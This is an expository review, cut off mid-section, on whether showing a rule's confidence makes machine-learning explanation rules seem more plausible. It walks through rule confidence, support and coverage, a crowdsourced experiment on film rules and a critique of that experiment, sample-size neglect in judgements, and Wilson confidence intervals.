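# Does showing a rule's confidence make a machine-learning explanation more plausible? Evidence and cognitive biases

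## Explanation rules, their confidence, and what plausibility means

An explanation rule is an if-then statement that a machine-learning system, or a program that examines one, gives as the reason for a prediction. For example, a system that classifies mushrooms might give the rule "if the odor is foul, then the mushroom is poisonous". Programs that learn rules from data usually show each rule's confidence, which is the percentage of recorded cases meeting the rule's conditions for which its conclusion also held. This number may affect how far readers believe the rule. Explaining its effect requires psychology as well as statistics, because people weighing evidence depart from probability theory in ways that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s.

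### The parts of a rule

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, survey twenty psychological effects that could distort how people read such rules. Their standing example is this one:

IF veil is white AND odor is foul THEN mushroom is poisonous

The body of the rule, between IF and THEN, contains two conditions, both of which a mushroom must meet. The head, after THEN, is the conclusion. Kliegr and colleagues give the rule a confidence of 90% and a support of 5% for illustration. The following counts, also invented, would produce both figures.

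| | Poisonous | Edible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White veil and foul odor | 90 (*a*) | 10 (*b*) | 100 |
| All other mushrooms | 810 | 890 | 1,700 |
| Total | 900 | 900 | 1,800 (*N*) |

- Rule confidence is *a*/(*a* + *b*), here 90/100, or 90%.
- Support is the number of cases that match both body and head, *a* = 90, or the same number as a share of all cases, *a*/*N* = 90/1,800 = 5%.
- Coverage is the number of cases that match the body, *a* + *b* = 100.

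Rule confidence estimates a conditional probability, such as how likely a mushroom is to be poisonous given that it has a white veil and a foul odor. Coverage is the size of the sample used for that estimate. Nine poisonous mushrooms out of ten would also give a confidence of 90%, but with much less evidence.

The percentage doesn't show what share of the poisonous mushrooms the rule catches, or how common poisonous mushrooms are overall. This rule has 90% confidence but catches only 90 of the 900 poisonous mushrooms. Half of all the mushrooms in the table are poisonous, so meeting the rule's conditions raises the chance that a mushroom is poisonous from 50% to 90%. If 88% of them had been poisonous, the same confidence would have added almost no information.

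The terminology also varies, and some authors call rule confidence "precision". Support and coverage are easy to confuse. Kliegr and colleagues give an example in which 100 films match a rule's conditions and 80 of those also match its conclusion. They call the 100 the support, but by their own formulas the support is 80 and the coverage is 100.

Real mushroom data yields stronger rules than the invented examples. Researchers often test rule learners on a dataset of 8,124 mushroom records from a North American field guide. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) print a rule from that dataset whose only condition is a foul odor. It covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, so its confidence is 100% and its support is about 27%. Adding the white veil condition to the rule's body could not raise its confidence,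 and would either reduce its coverage or leave it unchanged.

### Where people meet such rules

Some models consist entirely of rules. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that learns short ordered lists of rules. On data about reoffending, its lists used only age, gender and counts of past crimes, and they were as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in the American justice system. Anyone can read such a list from top to bottom and find the rule that applied to a given person. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the whole set of rules describes the model globally, while the rule that fires for a particular case is a local explanation of that case.

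Other rule-based models combine many rules to make each prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes RuleFit, a method that gives each rule a weight and adds the weights up. One of its sample rules for heart disease adds 1.2 to a patient's risk score if the patient meets three conditions, on age, type of chest pain and a feature of the heart tracing. No single rule decides the prediction, so a clinician who sees one rule has seen only part of the reason for it.

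Rules can also explain a model that people cannot read, such as a neural network or a combination of hundreds of decision trees. A separate program looks for a rule that fits the model's behavior around one case. Anchors is a well-known method of this kind. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) gives this Anchors rule for a model that identifies species of iris: if the sepal is at most 3.0 wide and the petal more than 1.5 long, then the flower is versicolor. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), such a rule means that the model will with high probability give the same output for other cases that meet the conditions. Some definitions are stricter. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), which concerns language models that look up documents before they answer, requires the model to produce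 the target output every time the conditions hold.

The meaning of the counts depends on whether a rule was learned directly from mushroom records or imitates a model. In the first case, *b* is the number of mushrooms that met the rule's conditions but were edible. In the second, *b* is the number that met the conditions but got a different answer from the model, whatever the mushrooms really were, so a percentage computed from it measures how often the rule agrees with the model.

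Designers of an explanation program usually also have a choice of rules. *PREF-XAI* (2026) counts a rule as valid for a case if the case meets the rule's conditions and the rule's conclusion matches the model's prediction. It notes that the number of valid rules often grows exponentially when a dataset has many features or strongly correlated ones. Designers who show users only one rule need a criterion for choosing it, and an obvious candidate is how acceptable people find the rule.

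### What it is for a rule to be plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues define three properties that discussions of "interpretable" models tend to treat as one. A model is more *comprehensible* than another if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. It is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. It is more *plausible* if a user is more likely to accept it, in the dictionary sense of agreeing that it is satisfactory or right.

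Their weather examples show that an explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a model predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. This rule is comprehensible, since anyone with a calendar can apply it correctly, but nothing people know about weather supports it. The prediction that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is comprehensible and agrees with experience, but it may not satisfy someone who wants the forecast explained.

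In Fürnkranz and colleagues' account, a rule must be comprehensible to be justifiable, and justifiable to be plausible. This seems right for a careful reader, but it is doubtful as a description of what people do, because someone can misread a rule and like it more as a result. Kliegr and colleagues concede that a decision maker who finds a rule plausible has not necessarily understood it.

*Generating Possible Interpretations for Statistics from Linked Open Data* (Paulheim, 2012) presents Explain-a-LOD, a program that takes a published statistic, adds facts from a public database, and searches for rules that account for the numbers. One of its inputs was a ranking of 218 cities by quality of living. Eighteen students and researchers at a German university rated the plausibility of 75 of the program's hypotheses about cities and about corruption in countries, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

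In the ratings listed in Explain-a-LOD's *User Study*, participants gave an average of 3.78 to the rule that host cities of the Olympic Summer Games have a high quality of living. The rule that cities where someone has recorded music have a high quality of living averaged 2.28, and a version that also required at least 22 companies or organisations was rated 1.5. Fürnkranz and colleagues reprint several of these rules, both liked and disliked, as examples that all discriminate well between pleasant and unpleasant cities. They argue that the rules about recorded music do not contradict what people know, since a link between a city's music industry and its quality of living is reasonable. If so, the low ratings reflect a lack of plausibility, not of justifiability.

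Accurate rules could still receive low ratings if they sounded odd. According to Paulheim, the rule that cities with at least 18 bands and the headquarters of at most one airline founded in 2000 are good places to live was 98.0% accurate but had an average rating of 1.5. A rule based only on having at least 33 artists and bands was 88.6% accurate and averaged 2.72. In the corruption data, a rule about countries with international calling codes above 221 scored below 2, while a rule about African countries scored about 4. The two rules cover much the same countries, because those codes mostly belong to African countries.

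The sample was small, with eighteen people from one university, but their agreement was high, with a coefficient of about 0.90 for each set of hypotheses. Paulheim doesn't mention any accuracy figures on the questionnaire. If there were none, the ratings show how people judged a rule's content with little other information, but not how a visible percentage would have changed their ratings of the rules about the bands and the airline.

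### Plausible, true and faithful

A rule's plausibility depends on the reader. Its correctness does not, but "correct" can mean correct about the world or correct about the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for a different kind of explanation, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input features. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, because changing anything else will not get the loan. A cancer biologist cares little about the particular model and wants to know which genes determine the response to a drug.

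Chen and colleagues tried two ways of assigning the credit on both problems, and each did better on one of them. On real loan records, the method that credits only features the model uses was much better at finding changes that lowered an applicant's predicted risk of default. For the biologist's problem, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the method that shares credit among correlated features recovered more of the 40.

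For explanation rules, the corresponding properties are truth and faithfulness. A rule is true if the relation it states holds beyond the data that produced it. Agreement with the data is not enough, because a small or skewed dataset can contain patterns that exist nowhere else. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process.

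A plausible rule can be false. In an invented example, a collector records 40 mushrooms growing on dead wood, and all 40 happen to be edible. A rule learner produces "IF it grows on wood THEN it is edible", with a confidence of 100%. The rule is faithful because it is the model itself, and it is plausible because it agrees with folklore that many people find convincing. But it is false, because some deadly species also grow on wood.

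A plausible rule can also be unfaithful. Suppose a phone app classifies mushrooms from photographs. Its developers photographed all the poisonous specimens on a grey laboratory bench and the edible ones on grass, so the app learned to tell the bench from the grass. An explanation program compares the app's answers with the written records of the specimens and produces the rule "IF odor is foul THEN poisonous". The rule describes mushrooms very well, but it can't describe how the app classifies them, because a photograph has no smell. The rule's confidence could still be very high, since all the foul-smelling specimens were photographed on the bench.

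Asking users could not reveal whether the app's explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also warn against assuming that a model's explanations are faithful just because its designers call it interpretable. That assumption is mostly safe for a rule list, but a rule in an ordered list applies only when no rule above it does, so showing it alone leaves out part of the reason. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to grade faithfulness by degree, since an explanation simpler than its model is unlikely to be completely faithful.

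### Cognitive biases

When people's sense of plausibility consistently departs from the evidence, psychologists call this a cognitive bias. Kliegr and colleagues quote an encyclopedia that defines it as a "systematic error in judgment and decision-making common to all human beings". Systematic errors go in the same direction, so averaging more people's answers does not remove them. A judgement is an error only relative to some standard, which in this research is usually logic or probability theory.

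The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has disputed the whole approach for decades. People rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that ignore part of the information. In *Why Heuristics Work* (2008), Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to an environment. For example, people who use the recognition heuristic infer that if they have heard of only one of two cities, that city is the larger. This works well where big cities are the ones people hear about. It would fail for Chernobyl, which is famous for a nuclear accident, not its size. In one experiment, many people did set the heuristic aside when choosing between Chernobyl and a Chinese-sounding city that the experimenter had made up.

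Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, goes further and faults the standard itself in many famous experiments. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean "plausible" or "backed by evidence" when applied to a single event, and a person who takes it that way does not violate the laws of probability. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded the research on biases, replied that the flaw lay in people's judgements, not in the norms. Gigerenzer acknowledges that he is a party to this dispute. Kliegr and colleagues partly share his view. They include heuristics among their twenty effects even where these are not errors, and regard biases as strategies that once served survival, or as consequences of such strategies.

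The objection has some force for explanation rules. Some rule-learning programs discard every rule below a minimum support before showing the output. If that minimum is high enough, a reader who always prefers the rule with the higher confidence and ignores coverage will come to little harm. The same habit is harmful with an unfiltered list, where a rule may have 100% confidence only because it fits three cases by chance.

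### Two questions about the displayed figure

Asking whether rule confidence makes an explanation more plausible can mean two things, which need different experiments. One is whether people find a rule with a higher confidence, such as 90%, more plausible than a rule with a lower one, such as 60%. The other is whether people find the same explanation more plausible when its confidence is shown, whatever the value. In the study by Fürnkranz and colleagues, crowd workers chose between the two rules in a pair, and only some of them saw the confidence figures. Such choices can show whether displaying the figures favors the rule with the higher confidence, but not whether it makes both rules more plausible, because an equal gain for both would leave the choice unchanged.

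Showing a rule's confidence could make the rule seem more or less plausible. A percentage may suggest that somebody has measured something. But "IF odor is foul THEN poisonous" seems to have no exceptions when it appears alone, and adding "90%" shows that one in ten foul-smelling mushrooms was edible. To settle the question, a study would need to have people rate single explanations, with the confidence shown to some and hidden from others.

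## The experiment that showed users the confidence of rules

The third of the five experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues comes closest to testing whether showing a rule's confidence makes it more plausible, although participants compared rules instead of rating them one at a time. Participants who saw each rule's confidence and support tended to prefer the rule with higher confidence, while those who saw neither did not. Support had no clear effect even when participants could see it.

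### The method shared by all five experiments

Fürnkranz and colleagues recruited participants through CrowdFlower, a website where people did small online tasks for small payments. The five experiments used 2,958 judgements by 390 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. In the first three, which accounted for 2,056 of the judgements, workers chose the more plausible of two rules that a program had learned from data. In the other two, they rated single attributes or conditions.

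The rules came from four datasets: the mushroom records, deaths from traffic accidents by country, the quality of living in cities, and film ratings from Metacritic. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted topics that anybody could follow but where few people could tell whether a rule was true, so that workers would rely on common sense. Two learning programs produced 158 pairs of rules, typically a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. *Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of Rule-based Machine Learning Models* (Kliegr, 2017), a doctoral thesis, describes the same experiments in more detail and adds that both rules in a pair always had the same conclusion. Workers therefore never had to decide whether a film was good or bad, only which rule seemed to give better reasons for the shared conclusion. A script turned the rules into ordinary sentences and randomized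 their order within each pair.

The instructions defined "plausible" with phrases from dictionaries, such as "seeming reasonable or probable" and "seeming likely to be true", and the definition was repeated below every question. Workers did not have to check any facts and were warned that the rules might be incorrect. They answered on a five-step scale from a strong preference for one rule, through no preference, to a strong preference for the other. They earned seven US cents per judgement and could type a reason for their choice.

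Several checks were meant to keep out careless workers. Participants needed a good record on the site and had to score at least 70% on a quiz before starting. The standard quiz questions showed two rules that differed only in the order of their conditions, so the correct answer was "no preference". More of these questions were hidden among the real ones. The site also removed anyone who finished a page of five questions in under three minutes.

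These checks test attention, not skill with numbers. To see whether CrowdFlower workers reason like other people, Kliegr gave 150 of them a well-known probability problem. Many people given this problem judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among the workers, 68% made this error, close to the 72% in an earlier study on Amazon's similar platform but below the 85% in the original experiment with students.

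Fürnkranz and colleagues coded the choices from −2 (strong preference for the second rule) to +2 (strong preference for the first) and calculated rank correlations, mainly Kendall's tau. For rule confidence, tau is based on two numbers from each judgement, the first rule's confidence minus the second's and the worker's coded preference. Every judgement is compared with every other. Suppose the first rule leads by ten percentage points in one judgement and trails by five in another. The comparison counts in favor of a link between confidence and preference if the preference for the first rule was stronger in the judgement where it led, and against a link if it was weaker. Tau is the share of comparisons in favor minus the share against, adjusted for ties, and it runs from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.24 means that about 62% of comparisons were in favor and 38% against.

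### What the workers saw

For Experiment 3, Fürnkranz and colleagues used only the 32 pairs of rules about films. In the other three datasets, the two rules in a pair had the same or nearly the same confidence and support, so showing these values would have done little to distinguish them.

One group of workers saw the bare rules. For the other group, a block of additional information followed each rule. The article prints one pair as a sample:

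| | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | English-language film | English-language film, released in 2010 |
| Conclusion | Rated as bad | Rated as bad |
| Films that match the conditions (coverage) | 995 | 55 |
| Films that also match the conclusion (support) | 518 | 29 |
| Rule confidence | 52% | 53% |

The second rule's confidence is only one percentage point higher. If the films were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way for the second rule and about 3 for the first, so the difference could easily be due to chance and gave workers no good reason to choose the second rule. The 55 films from 2010 are also among the 995 covered by the first rule. Of the other 940, 489 had bad ratings, which is again 52%. Knowing that a film came out in 2010 is therefore almost no help in predicting its rating, and the first rule has far more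 evidence behind it.

For each rule, the workers saw the additional information as a five-sentence paragraph after a second copy of the rule, not as a table like this one. The paragraph gave the number of films that matched the conditions, the number the rule "predicted correctly", and the confidence as a percentage, then restated these figures in other words. The percentage appeared twice, once labelled "confidence". The two counts appeared three times each, but the word "support" did not appear.

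### The results

Each group had 40 workers and gave 160 judgements, five for each pair of rules. The article reports a tau between rule confidence and preference of 0.00 (p = .938) among workers who saw no figures and 0.24 (p < .001) among those who saw them. For support, tau was −0.07 without the figures and −0.08 with them, and neither differed significantly from zero. The caption of the article's results table mislabels the groups, but the column headings are correct and match the text.

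The thesis and the article give different correlations for the workers who saw no figures. Kliegr collected judgements of the film rules without figures from two groups. The first took the ordinary entry quiz, as did the workers who saw the figures. The second also had to answer harder questions about the meaning of "and", so it is a worse match. The article's correlations of 0.00 and −0.07, and their p-values, are identical to the thesis's values for the second group. The article seems to have taken them from the wrong column, although its numbers of workers and judgements are those of the first group.

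| Kendall's tau with preference | Figures hidden, harder quiz (printed in the article) | Figures hidden, ordinary quiz (the matching group) | Figures shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule confidence | 0.00 (p = .938) | 0.05 (p = .418) | 0.24 (p < .001) |
| Support | −0.07 (p = .402) | −0.18 (p = .027) | −0.08 (p = .361) |

The correction makes little difference to the finding on rule confidence, because 0.05 is still close to zero, but it matters more for support. In the matching group, workers who could not see the counts tended to prefer the rule with lower support, presumably because of its wording or content. This tendency was weaker when the counts were visible. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that people largely ignore support, but the corrected figures are also consistent with a small shift toward the better-supported rule, and the sample is too small to tell which interpretation is right.

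The effects of confidence and support are also hard to separate when the correlation for each is calculated separately. In the sample pair, the rule with the higher confidence has the lower support. If many of the 32 pairs were like this, workers who chose the rule with higher confidence would usually also have chosen the one with lower support, which would partly hide any weight they gave to support. An analysis that included both measures together could have addressed this.

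Other correlations in the thesis suggest that workers paid somewhat less attention to the content of the rules when the figures were shown. Other workers had rated how strongly each condition pointed to a good or a bad film. The tau between preference and the rating of a rule's strongest condition was 0.22 with the figures hidden and 0.15 with them shown. Workers who did not see the figures also tended to prefer the rule whose least prominent condition was more obscure, as measured by links between Wikipedia articles. Kliegr interprets this as a preference for specific categories over broad ones. That correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the figures were shown. Kliegr does not test whether either fall was larger than chance would produce.

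All of these results are correlations, and the article does not report how often workers chose the rule with the higher confidence. Tau also uses only the order of the confidences, so it can't show whether workers responded to a one-point difference or only to a difference of twenty points.

### Did the figures cause the preference?

Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that the relationship between displayed confidence and plausibility is causal because the two groups differed only in whether they saw the additional information, and confidence was related to preference only in the group that saw it. Using the same 32 pairs in both groups strengthens the design. If people dislike a certain category of film, for example, that dislike should affect both groups, so it can't by itself explain why the correlation changed.

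For the argument to hold, the two groups must also have been similar. Researchers usually ensure this through random assignment, but neither the article nor the thesis describes any. Each version of the survey was a separate task that workers chose to join, and Kliegr ran the tasks at different times of day over several months. CrowdFlower offered no way to stop workers from joining several similar tasks, although Kliegr thinks this was rare because the site reportedly had five million workers. The article does report that the groups were similar in one respect, with US workers giving 80 of the 160 judgements with the figures hidden and 84 of those with the figures shown.

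In the thesis, 14% of candidates failed the entry quiz when the figures were hidden, but only 5% failed when they were shown. (The article gives 5% for both groups.) Kliegr attributes the difference to the figures giving away the answer, since the two rules in a standard quiz question were really the same rule and so had identical figures. The quiz may therefore have removed fewer inattentive people from the group that saw the figures. It may also have taught that group to use them, because a worker who learns that equal figures mean "no preference" could easily infer that unequal figures are a reason to prefer one rule.

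The article also does not test the difference between the groups, which its causal claim depends on. It tests only whether each tau differs from zero, and one coefficient can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. The corrected figures allow a rough check. The p-value for the tau of 0.05 implies a standard error of about 0.06. If the other group's standard error was similar, the difference of 0.19 is a little more than twice its own standard error, which would just pass the usual 5% threshold.

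That check wrongly assumes that all the judgements are independent. Workers gave an average of four each, and someone who pays attention to percentages in one question will probably do so in the next. Judgements of the same pair are also related. Five workers judged each pair, but there were only 32 differences in confidence. In the extreme case where five judgements of a pair contained no more information than one, the sample size would be 32, and a tau of 0.24 would fall just short of significance. The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two cases, especially since averaging the five judgements would probably have raised the correlation.

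Fürnkranz and colleagues defend using single judgements as conservative, because correlations between averages are generally larger. This is fair for the size of tau, but the p-values are not conservative, since they were calculated as if related judgements were independent. Kliegr recommends that future experiments take far fewer judgements from each worker, possibly only one.

Two groups of CrowdFlower workers judged the same 80 pairs of traffic rules without seeing any confidence figures, and the only planned difference was that one group took a harder quiz. The tau between rule confidence and preference was 0.10 in one group and −0.09 in the other, both significant at the 5% level. The difference of 0.19 is the same as the corrected difference for films. The comparison is not quite fair, because the confidences within most traffic pairs were almost equal and a few pairs may have produced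 both correlations. It's also possible that the harder quiz changed how people chose. Even so, since two groups can differ this much without seeing the figures, a difference of this size is not enough to show that the figures were responsible for the result with films.

Even so, the causal conclusion is probably right. The instructions defined "plausible" as seeming probable or likely to be true, and one group also saw the percentage of cases in which each rule had been right. It would be surprising if the percentage had no influence on their choices. The size of the effect is less certain, and could be considerably smaller or larger than 0.24 suggests. Fürnkranz and colleagues have published the responses, so other researchers could estimate the effect with a model that allows for differences between workers and between pairs.

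### How far the result extends

The confidence figures came with a good deal of text, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Workers who saw the additional information spent an average of 7 minutes 26 seconds on a page of questions, compared with 6 minutes 3 seconds for the matching group. They also gave reasons more often, writing more than ten characters for 125 of their 160 judgements, compared with 104 in the matching group. The display may have made them more careful in general, as well as showing them which rule had the higher confidence.

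The wording may also have mattered. The display described the 518 badly rated films as correct predictions but did not mention the 477 films for which the first rule was wrong. It also named the percentage and used it to sum up the rule, while the counts had no name and looked like steps in calculating the percentage. This presentation may be part of the reason workers paid little attention to support, though psychologists have other explanations that do not depend on it. An experiment could measure the effect of the presentation by showing some workers only the percentage, others only the counts, and others the explanatory text without numbers.

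The experiment also covered only one topic, films, which Kliegr names as a limitation. Films are familiar, and being wrong about them does little harm. People judging rules about poisonous mushrooms might care more about the number of cases, or might trust their own knowledge over any figure. The sample rules were also right only slightly more than half the time, whereas almost all the mushroom rules in the study had a confidence of 100%. A difference between 52% and 60% may not affect people the same way as one between 92% and 100%.

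The participants were not experts either. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they had no psychologist to help design the experiments. A doctor or data analyst who uses such rules at work may know that a percentage based on 55 cases is unreliable, but may equally have learned to sort rules by confidence and read from the top.

### Why a choice between two rules is not enough

Perfect random assignment and a much larger sample would still have left one part of the question unanswered. Suppose that the plausibility of a rule, when its figures are on display, is the sum of three parts:

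plausibility = *v* + *d* + *k* × *c*

Here *v* is the plausibility of the rule's content alone, *d* is the effect of seeing any figures at all, and *c* is the rule's confidence. The number *k* is the weight that people give to confidence. When a worker compares two rules, the preference depends on the difference between their plausibilities:

(*v*₁ − *v*₂) + *k* × (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

The term *d* cancels out because it was the same for both rules. The experiment therefore gives evidence that *k* is greater than zero, but it can't show whether *d* is positive, negative or zero.

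For example, suppose workers would rate the plausibility of both sample rules at 60 out of 100 if they saw no figures. Seeing the figures might raise the ratings to 70 and 72, because numbers make the rules look scientific, or lower them to 40 and 42, because workers see that both rules are wrong almost half the time. In both cases workers would prefer the second rule by two points, so the experiment would record the same answers.

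With rules this weak, the second outcome seems more likely. People who read that the first rule holds for only 518 of 995 films may well find it less believable than before, yet still choose it over a rule with a confidence of 51%. A confidence of 98% could easily make a rule more believable. If so, whether showing confidence makes an explanation more plausible would depend on how the figure compares with what the reader had assumed.

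A forced comparison may also overstate how much a rule's confidence influences people in other settings. The two rules in the sample pair are nearly identical, and few workers could have had a strong opinion about whether bad ratings are more typical of English-language films in general or of those from 2010, so the percentages gave them an easy way to decide. Someone who receives a single explanation, such as for a rejected loan application, has no second percentage to compare and may not know whether 80% is high or low for that kind of rule.

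In their 2020 article in *Machine Learning*, Fürnkranz and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier experiment confirming the effect of displayed confidence, and they asked for replications in other domains. No replication of Experiment 3 appears to have been published since. No study appears to have asked people to rate the same single rule with and without its confidence.

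## Why people weigh rule confidence and neglect the number of cases

The workers who saw figures for the film rules tended to prefer the rule with the higher confidence, while the number of films supporting it had no clear effect. Psychologists had found the same pattern decades earlier in judgements about births and coins. People respond strongly to a proportion and only weakly to the size of the sample. Two other errors, base-rate neglect and confusion of the inverse, can also affect how people interpret a rule's confidence.

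### The hospital problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked 95 people about a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Around half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital recorded the days on which more than 60% of its newborns were boys. Participants had to say which hospital recorded more such days, or whether the numbers were about the same.

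The smaller hospital has more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. If each baby is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, at least 10 of its 15 babies will be boys on about 15% of days, or 55 days a year. The larger hospital needs at least 28 boys out of 45, which happens on about 7% of days, or 25 days a year. Only 22% of participants chose the smaller hospital, and most thought both hospitals would have about the same number of such days.

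Tversky and Kahneman attribute such answers to the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles its source. A day with 60% boys resembles a population with 50% boys equally well in either hospital, because the comparison ignores the number of births. For an explanation rule, the share of boys corresponds to rule confidence and the number of births to coverage. Rules that cover few cases show extreme confidence values by chance more often than rules that cover many.

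### Strength and weight

Tversky and the psychologist Dale Griffin later developed a more general account that distinguishes the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how much of it there is, or how credible it is). A glowing letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer hardly knows the candidate. If people attend mainly to strength, they will be overconfident when evidence is strong but has little weight, and underconfident when it is weak but has a lot of weight. Both terms refer to the person's certainty, not to the confidence of a rule.

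The account appeared in 1992 as *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. An earlier manuscript, enclosed with *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force, describes the experiments. In one, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that favored either heads or tails, landing on the favored side three times out of five. They saw the results of between 3 and 33 spins, always with more heads than tails, and judged the probability that the coin favored heads. The student with the most accurate answers won $20.

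The correct answer depends only on how many more heads than tails there were. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same amount, so *h* heads and *t* tails give odds of 1.5 to the power (*h* − *t*). Five more heads than tails give odds of 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%, whether there were 5 spins or 33.

| Result | Share of heads | Correct probability | Students' median judgement |
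|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 heads in 9 spins | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 11 heads in 17 spins | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students' median judgement was within four percentage points of the share of heads in all 12 samples except the two without any tails. Many students seem to have answered a question about the probability of a hypothesis by giving the proportion of heads in the sample. A reader who takes a rule confidence of 90% to mean that the rule has a 90% chance of being true makes the same substitution.

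Griffin and Tversky also measured how much people's judgements depended on strength (the difference between the shares of heads and tails) and weight (the number of spins). The logarithm of the correct odds is proportional to strength times weight, so doubling either should double it. An equation of the same form fitted the median judgements well, but with an exponent of 1.0 for strength and only 0.17 for weight. Doubling the number of spins therefore raised the logarithm of the judged odds by only about an eighth.

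Underconfidence was the larger error in this experiment. The students were only slightly too certain after 5 heads in 5 spins, but far too uncertain after 19 heads in 33. Kliegr and colleagues stress the opposite error, that analysts will overrate explanation rules with high confidence and low support. The coin results suggest that analysts may also underrate a rule with moderate confidence and thousands of cases. It isn't clear which error would be larger with real rules, because they can have any true rate, while the coin had only two possible biases.

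The same pattern appeared in another of the experiments, in which students interviewed a stranger for five minutes and then predicted that person's choices in a game where players could cooperate or compete. On average, they were 83% sure of their predictions, but only 68% of the predictions were correct. When they predicted their own choices, about which they had much more evidence, they were 84% sure and 81% correct. Tversky and Kahneman had found in 1971 that even researchers trained in statistics drew overly bold conclusions from small samples.

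### Why the proportion has more influence

Griffin and Tversky say they do not try to explain why strength dominates weight. The representativeness heuristic is one possible explanation. They also discuss "prediction by evaluation", in which people judge how impressive the evidence is and offer that judgement as a prediction. In a 1973 experiment, participants read a college counselor's short descriptions of first-year students. One group estimated what percentage of the class had more favorable descriptions, and another predicted what percentage would get higher grades. Such descriptions are a poor guide to grades, so the predictions should have been much closer to the average than the evaluations, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

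Another finding in the Air Force report may be relevant, although Tversky does not apply it to sample size. People give more weight to information in the same units as their answer. Participants predicted the market value of 12 companies from the previous year's value in dollars and a ranking by profits. Those who answered in dollars gave the dollar figure twice as much relative weight as those who predicted a rank.

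Rule confidence is a percentage, and people often express likelihood as a percentage. A count, such as 55 films, does not translate directly into a probability. People could therefore rely more on confidence than on the number of cases when they have to say how probable a rule is. This explains less about the experiment with film rules, where workers rated their preference on a five-step scale.

### How precise the percentages are

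A standard way to combine rule confidence with sample size is to calculate a range of plausible values for the true rate. The 95% Wilson interval is suitable for proportions, even in small samples. If *p* is the rule confidence, *n* the coverage, and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95% of random samples. The table applies the formula to six rules. The first two are the film rules that workers compared, the next two are invented, and the last two come from the mushroom data.

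| Rule | Cases that fit, out of those covered | Rule confidence | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-language film → bad rating | 518 of 995 | 52% | 49% to 55% |
| English-language film from 2010 → bad rating | 29 of 55 | 53% | 40% to 65% |
| Invented rule with many cases | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Invented rule with few cases | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Foul odor → poisonous | 2,160 of 2,160 | 100% | 99.8% to 100% |
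| Grows among leaves, white stalk below ring → poisonous | 3 of 3 | 100% | 44% to 100% |

The interval for the 2010 films contains the interval for English-language films in general. Detecting a real difference between 52% and 53% would take roughly 39,000 films for each rule, and there would still be a one-in-five chance of missing it.

The two invented rules are based on a pair from Kliegr and colleagues, in which one rule has a confidence of 80% and the other has a confidence of 90% but a tenth of the support. The rule that holds for 9 cases out of 10 ranks first by confidence but second by the lower end of the interval, which is 60% for that rule and 71% for the other. Both intervals are centered on about 79%, but the interval for the rule with fewer cases is much wider.

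In these calculations, the sample size is the coverage. Kliegr et al. and Fürnkranz et al. instead treat support as the weight of evidence. But support equals rule confidence times coverage, so it partly measures strength. A rule that holds for 100 cases out of 100 has the same support as one that holds for 100 out of 1,000, although the second rule's confidence is based on ten times as many cases. The distinction matters little for high-confidence rules, because their support and coverage are nearly equal.

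Programs often give support as a share of the whole dataset, which makes the sample size harder to see. One percent of a million records is 10,000 cases, while 10% of a thousand records is only 100. Kliegr and colleagues cite research in which people judged a sample's accuracy by its share of the population, when they should have considered its absolute size. Readers who make this mistake could trust a rule based on the 100 cases more than one based on the 10,000.

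### Long rules that fit few cases

Neglecting coverage is especially risky with machine-learned rules because the programs search through so many candidates. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records and 20 yes-or-no attributes, each true of a random half of the records. A coin toss has decided whether each record is "good" or "bad", so there is nothing to learn. There are 40 possible one-condition rules that predict "good", and each covers about 500 records. None is at all likely to reach 80% confidence.

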